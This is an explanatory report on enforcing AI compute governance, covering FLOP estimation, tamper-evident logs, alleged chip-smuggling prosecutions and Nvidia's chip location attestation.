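# Audit and provenance systems as enforcement infrastructure for AI compute governance

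## Compute rules and the records needed to enforce them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that AI systems need. Developers train large models in data centres on thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100. Since 2022 governments have written a growing number of compute-based rules, which impose duties or bans once someone holds, supplies or uses more than a set amount of computing power. All of these rules depend on records, because officials need to know how many chips a company has or how long it ran them to enforce a limit, and that information usually originates with the company.

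### Why regulators chose chips

AI models are built from data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares these inputs as targets for regulation and rates compute highest on four counts: outsiders can detect it, owners can exclude others from it, anyone can quantify it, and few firms produce it. Compute rates highest mostly because chips are physical objects. People can copy a published algorithm or dataset almost for free, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. A chip in use is unavailable to anyone else, and whoever holds it can shut a user out by unplugging it. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a large data centre can cost several billion dollars to build.

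Very few firms can make such chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator with access to these few firms could in principle count every new AI chip as it leaves the factory.

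Counting the chips already in the world is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and about 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Far fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of them. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Chips can therefore be counted when they leave the factory or belong to large owners, but are much harder to count after a few resales.

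Even when compute is counted accurately, it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and that some narrow models with dangerous uses need little compute to begin with. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from regulation, which spares most users but leaves those narrow models uncovered. Koopmanschap and Barten identify a similar limit on enforcement, where finding hidden facilities is the first task to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Compute rules suit the largest current projects, and any fixed threshold becomes less effective each year.

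### Three kinds of rule

The oldest compute rules govern who may own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. The typical breach is diversion, in which controlled goods go to a user or country they were not authorised for. To detect diversion, BIS needs to know, long after the sale, where a chip is and who has it.

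A company barred from buying a chip can still rent one abroad over the internet, so a second kind of rule governs remote use. The US rule on remote access set for November 2026 counts rented chips by total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, with a threshold of 12,000,000. Enforcing this kind of rule requires records about customers more than hardware. The supplier has to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service, which banks and regulators call a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

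Training-compute thresholds attach duties to a model or its developer once training has taken more than a set number of calculations (10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, 10^26 in US state law). The thresholds apply regardless of who owns the machines or where they are, so someone has to add up the calculations used to train each model across every machine and supplier.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined what these rules assume. Export controls assume that someone can verify the end user after the sale, notice diversion through third countries and stop a barred company from renting equivalent computing power, but they provide no means of doing so. Training thresholds assume an accurate count of the compute used. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking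 them. Measuring and reporting computing power have proved feasible, but governments have mostly not built the means to verify it, although Sastry and colleagues described all three as easy in 2024.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Training thresholds are set in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP, which can be estimated in two ways.

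One starts from the model. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its training tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other starts from the hardware:

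training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

By the first formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at the number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. The training run would therefore need about 4.4 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take a little over 18 days. Later calculations use the same formula, peak speed and utilisation.

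Llama 3 70B, a model of this size that Meta released in April 2024, provides a check on the estimate. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens and reported 6.4 million H100 hours of pretraining, about 45% above the estimate. If the token count was exactly 15 trillion, the chips averaged about 28% utilisation over those hours instead of 40%. Restarts and idle stretches may explain part of the difference, since Meta's figure is total chip time.

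A regulator that had only Meta's chip-hours and applied the hardware formula would get 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, just under the European threshold, and 1.1 × 10^25 at 50%, just over it. The assumed utilisation would determine whether the model falls under extra duties, so even an accurate log of chip-hours is not enough unless the developer also records utilisation.

The European Commission (2025) allows both methods in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, calling them "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade-press account, puts the permitted error at 30%. Developers must also keep records of how they made the estimate, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).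 In the Llama example, the two methods, each with a plausible input, differ by more than the permitted error. An inspector who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the developer was careless or chose a convenient estimate.

### Logs, provenance and anomaly detection

Proposals for closing this gap often include three kinds of tools. An audit log is a record of events that one party keeps so that another can later check what happened. Provenance is the documented history of where a thing came from and who handled it, such as a chip's path from factory to rack, or a model's path from data and code to its finished parameters (its "weights"). Anomaly detection is the automatic flagging of records that depart from an expected or declared pattern. Inspectors can use the flags to decide which records to read first, but a flag alone doesn't establish a breach.

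In a hypothetical case, a customer rents 10,000 chips for 18 days. The provider's log gives the dates and the number of chips. Provenance records show whether those chips reached the data centre under a valid export licence. An anomaly detector flags the rental because the customer had said it was a film studio that needed 200 chips.

Most computer logs were not designed for enforcing rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes logging from producing evidence. Programmers write ordinary logs to find faults, and they choose what to record without guaranteeing anything about what they leave out. Evidence has to serve an auditor or regulator who arrives months later and may see only some of the files, so every decision needs a record, every record needs the same format and enough context to be understood alone, and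 any alteration has to be detectable.

Tallam adds that the system must distinguish a missing record from a record that nothing happened. A blank week in a data centre's log could mean idle chips or deleted lines. If the software writes an entry every hour even when the chips are idle, a blank week can only be a fault or a deletion. Tallam tested the approach on a thousand synthetic workflows and found that reconstruction from partial records never left out an action that had taken place. Because the test used Tallam's own software and invented data, it supports the design but gives little evidence of how a reluctant company would keep its records. Tallam was also writing about AI agents inside businesses, though the legal need is the same for chip-hours.

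### What a hash chain proves

The standard way to make alteration detectable is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same one. In a chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a cloud provider's log with three entries, using invented hashes cut to four characters:

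| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March: customer A, 2,000 chips, 24 hours | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 2 March: customer B, 8,000 chips, 24 hours | 7c1e | a94d |
| 3 | 3 March: customer A, 2,000 chips, 24 hours | a94d | 03fb |

Suppose the provider later changes 8,000 chips to 800 to protect customer B. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry two now gets, say, e5b2. Entry three still contains the original hash, a94d, and the mismatch exposes the change. This makes the log tamper-evident, which means that people can still alter it, but others can detect the change.

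The provider can, however, put e5b2 into entry three and recalculate that hash too, which yields perhaps 61d8. The whole chain is then consistent, and an inspector who sees only the provider's copy will find nothing wrong. The forgery fails only if somebody outside the company already holds 03fb, the latest hash of the true chain. A regulator, an auditor or a customer can easily keep this hash, because it is one short string that represents the whole history up to that point. Without such a holder, the provider could also keep two chains and show them to different visitors.

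Beshane (2026) built a working prototype of signed and chained records for AI systems and described its limits in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*. The software preserves the user identity, model name and time that a caller supplies, but does not verify them. If the provider had written 800 chips on 2 March in the first place, the chain would have preserved that false figure just as it would a true one. A chain also cannot prove that the records are complete. If an operator routes a job around the logging software, no entry is created, so the chain shows no gap.

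Beshane also measured a slowdown that designers tend to overlook, which comes from waiting for each record to reach permanent storage before confirming an action. Without that wait, a crash between confirmation and storage erases the evidence. On one Apple M4 Pro computer, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it did not wait for storage and about 242 when it did. This is a serious slowdown for a service that logs every question to a chatbot, but it hardly affects compute records. A provider with 100,000 chips that wrote one entry per chip per hour would need about 28 entries a second.

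### Five requirements for enforcement

Technology of this kind covers only part of what enforcement needs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) point out that companies have growing reasons to obscure their own reports, and propose that the firms renting out chips act as record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers. They compare these firms to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Keeping records would not, without the other two jobs, prevent anyone from boarding.

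The following five requirements apply to every case in later sections. The right-hand column of the table shows how a developer could hide the 4.4-million-chip-hour run from the earlier example if one of them were missing.

| Requirement | What it demands | How the run escapes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every chip, customer or training run under the rule appears in the records | The developer splits the run among three cloud companies, and nobody adds up the total |
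| Integrity | Nobody can change or delete an entry without leaving a trace | The provider reduces the chip count after the event |
| Identity | Each entry belongs to a real device and a real legal person | A shell company signs the rental contract |
| Independent checking | Someone without a stake in the result can test the record against other evidence | The regulator receives a total and has no meter reading or invoice to compare with it |
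| Consequence | A gap or false entry leads to a penalty, a lost licence or lost access to chips | The regulator finds the gap and can only ask for an explanation |

In practice, a record system can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A hash chain provides only integrity. Cloud billing records already contain chip types and chip-hours, and Ansari rates their use for monitoring as possible today. They are weakest on completeness, because each provider's records cover only its own services and omit chips that a developer owns itself. Attestation, a statement signed with a cryptographic key held in the hardware, can establish which chip is running but not who is paying for it.

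How strict each requirement should be is debatable. On integrity, Ansari argues for tamper evidence of the sort that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seeks in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof hardware, which a state with enough time and money could probably defeat. Tamper evidence seems the right standard, but it relies more on inspection and enforcement, because a seal deters tampering only if someone checks it and can act on what they find.

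Recording and checking systems count as enforcement infrastructure when their gaps and findings have legal consequences.

### The case for optional tools

An optional add-on is a governance tool that its user may decline, switch off or ignore without legal consequence. By definition it fails the fifth requirement, and it usually fails the first because companies with something to hide are the most likely to decline it. It may still do very well on integrity or identity, sometimes better than the paperwork required by law.

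There are still good reasons to start with optional tools. They can be quick to introduce, since a chip maker can ship new software in months, while a threshold written into law stays the same until legislators or officials amend it. They can also be cheap when they use existing data. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already collect much of the data monitoring would need, because they use it for billing and to run their services.

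They also leave room for mistakes. Some of the most ambitious devices, such as meters inside the chip that count operations, do not exist as working products, so a rule requiring them today could not be met. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. A government that rushed a design into law might be stuck with a bad design.

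Intrusion is the most important consideration. Detailed records of who computes what can expose trade secrets and private data, and they concentrate power in whoever reads them. Sastry and colleagues treat these as risks of compute governance and call for legal safeguards around any control. A company can refuse an excessive demand if the tool is voluntary.

Legal duties can also be revoked. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The UK has taken a voluntary approach from the start, with its AI Security Institute testing models before release by agreement with the developers. Ansari grants that this avoids thresholds that go out of date, but it works only while the developers keep agreeing, and the UK has no method for verifying compliance if one stops.

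## Diverted AI servers: paper records and site inspections

Export control enforcement has so far relied mainly on paper records. The seller of an AI server collects documents about the buyer, ships the server, and may later send someone to check that it is still at the documented location. US prosecutors have described several cases in which servers allegedly reached China even though their paperwork appeared to be in order.

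### How a server's history is recorded

The provenance of an exported server usually rests on a few ordinary business records and, sometimes, a visit.

| Record | Who produces it | What it should establish | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The buyer | Who will use the servers, and where | The seller, by looking into the buyer's business and premises |
| Purchase order | The buyer | What the buyer ordered, and at what price | The seller, and the bank that handles the payment |
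| Packing list | The exporter | What left the country, and its first destination | Customs officers at either end |
| Serial number | The manufacturer | Which machine this is | Anyone with the seller's list and access to the machine |
| Inspection report | The seller's auditor or a BIS officer | That the servers are still there | Somebody who makes a second visit |

The end-user statement matters most because the legality of the sale depends on who will use the server and where. It is also the hardest document to check remotely, since it describes what a buyer intends to do.

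Officials do not always see these documents before a server ships. When the sales described below took place, the US required a licence for exports to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, The Straits Times reported in *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. A licence application lets BIS study the buyer in advance. Without one, the main check before shipment was the compliance department of the company that wanted to make the sale.

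### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

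Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the announcement, at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The announcement gives no overall total for what reached China.

The central false record was the claim that Company-1 was the end user, and Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have doubted it. As Company-1's orders grew, they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. Someone outside the sales operation could probably have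 exposed a false lease by phoning the building's owner.

Site visits did no better than paper records. The defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers while the real machines were already in China. Some of the replicas were on display for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Stickers can be moved between machines, but a replica cannot start, so switching on a few of the machines would have been a better test.

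The Justice Department does not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to the group. Much of the evidence it describes was never meant for an inspector to see, including surveillance footage of the work in the warehouse and encrypted messages about order sizes, delivery addresses in China and ways to deceive the compliance team. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* puts the start of the alleged scheme around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges.

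In an earlier review, after Super Micro's auditor resigned in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) points out that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. Eleven transactions is a small sample, but a larger one might not have helped if the reviewers read only documents, because the scheme allegedly produced consistent paperwork.

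As of December 2026, Sun is the only one of the three who has been convicted. He pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) gives his sentencing date as September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it harder to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. Super Micro's independent directors reported in August that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

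### Twenty-seven servers to Kuala Lumpur

The second prosecution involves a much smaller seller and a simpler method. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him and unnamed partners of buying more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024 and sending them to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

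One order shows how this allegedly worked. In January 2024, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026), Lui emailed a partner that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers. The email included an export-compliance form in which the company accepted that US rules barred it from passing the servers to restricted destinations. Later that month, Lui sent a US manufacturer a purchase order for 27 of them.

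The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* reports that the 27 servers contained Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $282,000 each. They travelled from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. In March 2024, one of Lui's partners allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

The packing list for this shipment seems to have been accurate. It described 27 servers that required a licence for export to China, and they did go to Kuala Lumpur first. The allegedly false documents were those given to the manufacturer, which listed final users and destinations outside China. A customs officer could have opened the boxes and confirmed that the contents matched the list without learning where the servers would go next.

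The manufacturer was the first party able to check the stated destination, by asking for the data centre's address and contacting its operator. BIS could have inspected, but no licence application drew its attention to the sale. Malaysia introduced its own permit for re-exporting such chips only in July 2025. If the email is genuine, a Malaysian official knew where the servers were within about two months of the order. The US indictment came 30 months after the email.

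Another clue was that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A shipping company that pays for the servers it carries is probably acting for someone else. Prosecutors noticed a similar mismatch in an earlier Californian case against ALX Solutions. Fox News reported that, according to the complaint, ALX received numerous payments from companies in Hong Kong and China but none from the firms in Singapore and Malaysia that it had named as recipients.

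A conviction in Texas supports tracing payments as a way to investigate chip smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to prosecutors, the shipments travelled under descriptions such as "adapter modules" and more than $50 million in wire transfers traced back to China. The charges covered only October 2024 to May 2025, the month of his arrest. Bank records are useful in such cases because banks keep them for their own purposes and smugglers cannot rewrite them. They show who paid, but investigators need other evidence to find the chips.

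Lui's case is at a much earlier stage. He pleaded not guilty on 5 October 2026, and a judge granted bail of about $1.5 million, secured by three properties. His lawyer told the court that Lui had known since 2025 that an associate in New York was under investigation, according to World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*. The FBI has said that Lui sold to the Chinese government, but the account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. No court has ruled on either claim.

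### Where Megaspeed's chips went

Prosecutors in the Lui case claim to know where the servers ended up, but officials in several countries are still trying to trace those of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to a New York Times investigation that Shilov summarised in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

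The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request, Find Empty Server Racks* cites import records, reviewed by Reuters, that list H100 processors and related parts arriving at Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the subsidiary's premises at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips. This account comes from one unnamed Indonesian official, whom The Straits Times quoted in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official also said investigators believe much of the hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet.

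An empty room does not by itself show that chips were diverted, because Megaspeed also rents space at an industrial estate outside Jakarta and chips can move between sites for lawful reasons. The search does show that an import record cannot establish where a chip is a year later.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres. It needs no permit to import chips, but since July 2025 it has needed one to export them. In November 2026 the trade ministry and customs began checking whether any chips had left the country and, if so, whether they left lawfully, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that any did. Singapore suspects that servers declared to it as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere. Both could be right if the servers never reached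 Malaysia.

BIS had carried out its own shipment check at Megaspeed in June 2025, but the results are not public. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired a US law firm to inventory its chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed did not disclose how many chips it owns. An inventory could answer many of the open questions if outsiders can compare it with Nvidia's sales records and inspect the machines. As of December 2026 there is no public finding that Megaspeed broke US export rules.

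### How many chips go missing

The diversion figures in court cases are in dollars, so converting them to chips requires assumptions. The 27 servers in the Lui case cost about $282,000 each, and an H100 server of this type usually holds eight chips. At that price and chip count, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would come to about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips. Together, those chips could complete the 4.4-million-chip-hour training run from the previous section in under 13 days. All of Company-1's purchases would come to about 71,000 chips.

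These numbers are probably too high, since the Super Micro indictment also mentions newer and more expensive B200 chips. They also fit poorly with an FBI official's remark, in the Justice Department's announcement, that the defendants diverted "hundreds of servers". Even so, two prosecutions point to tens of thousands of chips, if the allegations hold and most of Company-1's servers went to China.

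Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators discover. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Such a wide range is to be expected, since nobody can observe the smuggling directly.

Ownership records only slightly narrow the uncertainty about diverted chips. In the Epoch AI figures in the previous section, about 3.36 million chips belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of those owners are presumably lawful, but a few hundred thousand diverted chips could be included in that number without causing a noticeable discrepancy in the totals.

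Nvidia plays down the problem. After the Super Micro charges, its spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" (quoted in Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). The company argues that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that enforcement works well. The lack of support must lower the value of a smuggled server. But this argument is about incentives and isn't based on a count of chips, and the buyers described in the indictment were apparently willing to go without support for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

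### Inspectors, informants and power bills

BIS has few people to send on inspections. Its fiscal 2025 budget was about $191 million for all its work, from licensing to investigations, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia. The timing of its visits is consistent with this shortage. Commerce did not inspect Company-1 until December 2025, although the company had been buying servers since 2024, and Megaspeed had existed for about two years before BIS checked it.

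More inspectors would help, but the dummy servers suggest that how they inspect matters as much as how many there are. Company-1's side allegedly had time to prepare the warehouse, so it must have known a visit was coming. It would be much harder to fool an officer who arrives at short notice, picks servers at random and starts them. Digital location checks, which test the chip directly, are an attempt to replace the visit.

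The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would encourage people who know about diversion to report it. As introduced in 2025, the bill would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information and protect them from retaliation. Staging thousands of fake servers requires many people. Warehouse workers, drivers, sales staff and the compliance employees whose holds disappeared may all have seen part of it, but they currently risk their jobs by reporting it and have no financial incentive to do so.

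A tip has already led to charges once without a reward. In early 2024, someone anonymously emailed BIS to report that an American company was trying to send restricted servers to China, and included screenshots of emails between the people arranging the deal. The email started the inquiry that CRN describes in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the three defendants meant to ship the chips through Thailand.

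A reward is a weak incentive when the fine it comes from can't be collected. Prosecutors described Hsu's company as a shell with virtually no assets, so a percentage of its fine would be worth little or nothing. The incentive would be strongest for employees of large manufacturers and data-centre companies, which can pay fines. It would be weaker for a warehouse worker at a firm like Company-1, who would also have to trust a foreign government to keep their name secret.

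Malaysia plans to have companies disclose their chip imports and power use, which would provide the continuing record after arrival that the cases above lacked. Subtracting permitted exports from imports gives the number of chips that should still be in the country. Power use then offers a rough test of whether they are there and running. By the figures in the previous section, 10,000 H100s need about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If a company has imported that many but draws only 2 megawatts, inspectors would have reason to visit it first, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as a delayed building.

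The method works best for large quantities. The 27 servers in the Lui case held about 216 chips and would have drawn some 270 kilowatts, which could easily go unnoticed in a large data centre's electricity bill. An owner could also keep consumption up by running older or unrestricted machines. Readings from the electricity company would count as independent evidence, but an operator's own declaration would be no more independent than the end-user statement. A new US licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries would add an official check before shipment, but no record of what happens afterwards.

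### Why legal force did not make the records reliable

Making false export statements is a crime, and conspiracy to violate the export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. The defendants had a legal duty to produce documents and allegedly met it by producing false ones. Legal force can ensure that a record exists, but the record's truth depends on the other four requirements, and the paper system is weak on all of them.

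The paper records are incomplete because they mostly stop at the first buyer. Nobody had to report regularly that a server was still in place, so no missing report would reveal a diversion. The records' integrity depended on documents that the interested parties wrote and on stickers that warm air could remove. Company-1 was a real firm with real executives, so a check of its registration would have found nothing wrong, but the claim that it would use the servers was false.

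The most serious failure was in independent checking, which could have made up for the other failures. Super Micro's compliance team raised the alarm, but it worked for the same company as the executives who allegedly overruled it. An auditor chosen by the suspects adds very little. The Commerce inspector had no stake in the sale, which is why the group allegedly took so much trouble over the warehouse.

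The remaining requirement, consequence, is the only one the system clearly meets, though usually too late to recover the chips. Hsu's case is an exception. Agents seized millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and prosecutors say they kept about $100 million more from leaving the country. In the Super Micro case, the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks, and the Commerce inspection came about seven months later.

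## Chip location checks: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

The replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled visitors who looked at boxes and stickers. A digital location check tests the chip itself. A server in a known place sends the chip a message over the internet, the chip signs a reply with a key that no other device holds, and the server times the exchange. A replica can't sign the reply because it lacks the key. The timing limits how far away a real chip can be, since a reply from Shenzhen can't reach a server in Singapore sooner than light could make the round trip.

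Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence that does part of this. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location check a legal condition of exporting advanced chips.

### How a chip can show where it is

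During manufacture, the chip maker puts a private cryptographic key into each chip, in circuits that ordinary software cannot read. The maker also issues a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip. Only the chip can sign data with its private key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that a signature came from that chip.

To run a check, the server sends the chip a random number it has never used before, and the chip signs the number and returns it. Because the number is new, an earlier reply can't be reused to pass the check. The signed reply is a form of attestation. It can also include measurements of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, so that the server can detect changes to the firmware.

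The server also notes how long the reply took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so

maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server, but only if the timed message is the one the chip signs. If other software on the computer answers the timing message, the server can measure the distance to that computer and separately identify the chip that signed, but it can't confirm that the chip is in that computer.

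The round trip takes longer because cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the chip's distance, and the chip may be much closer. A server could subtract a typical signing time to get a tighter estimate, but that estimate would be only as reliable as the assumed signing time.

### What a timed reply rules out

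Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is not in Shenzhen. Even if the signals travelled by radio, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away.

The same timed reply can't show whether a chip is in Singapore or Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Johor's capital is about 20 km from central Singapore, and light in fibre makes the round trip in about 0.2 milliseconds, less than the ordinary variation in network delay. In the Megaspeed inquiry, timed replies could show that a chip was not in China, but not whether it was in Singapore or Malaysia.

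Additional servers narrow the area, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. For example, a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Jakarta puts a chip within 200 km of the city, which rules out both Singapore and Johor. But this works only where someone runs a trusted server near the chips. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves little time for network delays and for producing the signature.

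| Result at a server in Singapore | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply in 5 ms | The chip is within about 500 km | Whether it is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia |
| Signed reply in 40 ms | The chip is within about 4,000 km | Whether it is in China or on a slow connection nearby |
| No reply | Nothing about the chip's location | Whether it is switched off, in storage, offline or gone |

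The method's main weakness is that replies can be slow or missing. A chip that is in a crate, awaiting repair or on a network without internet access gives the same result as one that has left the country, and a chip that is switched off can't be checked at all. A regulator could limit how long a chip may go without replying, for example by requiring the owner to connect it or show it to an inspector after a month. Missing replies would not prove a breach, but BIS could use them to decide where to send its few officers.

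Software checks save a lot of labour for chips that do respond. By the previous section's estimate, Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, bought nearly 9,000 servers holding about 71,000 chips. An officer who spent five minutes starting and testing each server would need more than four months of full-time work, while software could check all of them every day.

### What Fleet Intelligence records

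Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence for maintenance. A data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia's AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs). The agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's (2026) description of the agent's code, the readings include power, temperature, memory use and how busy each chip is. They do not show what the chips are computing.

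Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what else the agent collects. For each machine, the agent records a permanent identifier, the public and private internet addresses, the operating system and the time of the last restart. For each GPU, it records the model, a unique identifier and the serial number. Nvidia says it wants serial numbers for warranties, returns and inventory, and the public address for auditing and for tracing outside access. An export inspector could compare the serial numbers with sales records and use the public address as a first indication of the country.

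The tool's strongest evidence is about the chip's identity. In its technical post of May 2026, Nvidia describes an attestation process in which the agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or at the operator's request. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, which helps customers check for tampering and inspectors check for replicas.

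The tool supports attestation only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the chips at issue in the Lui, Hsu and Megaspeed cases. On Hopper chips, the agent reads and reports the serial number without a signature from the chip. This is a serious gap because millions of Hopper chips will remain in use for years.

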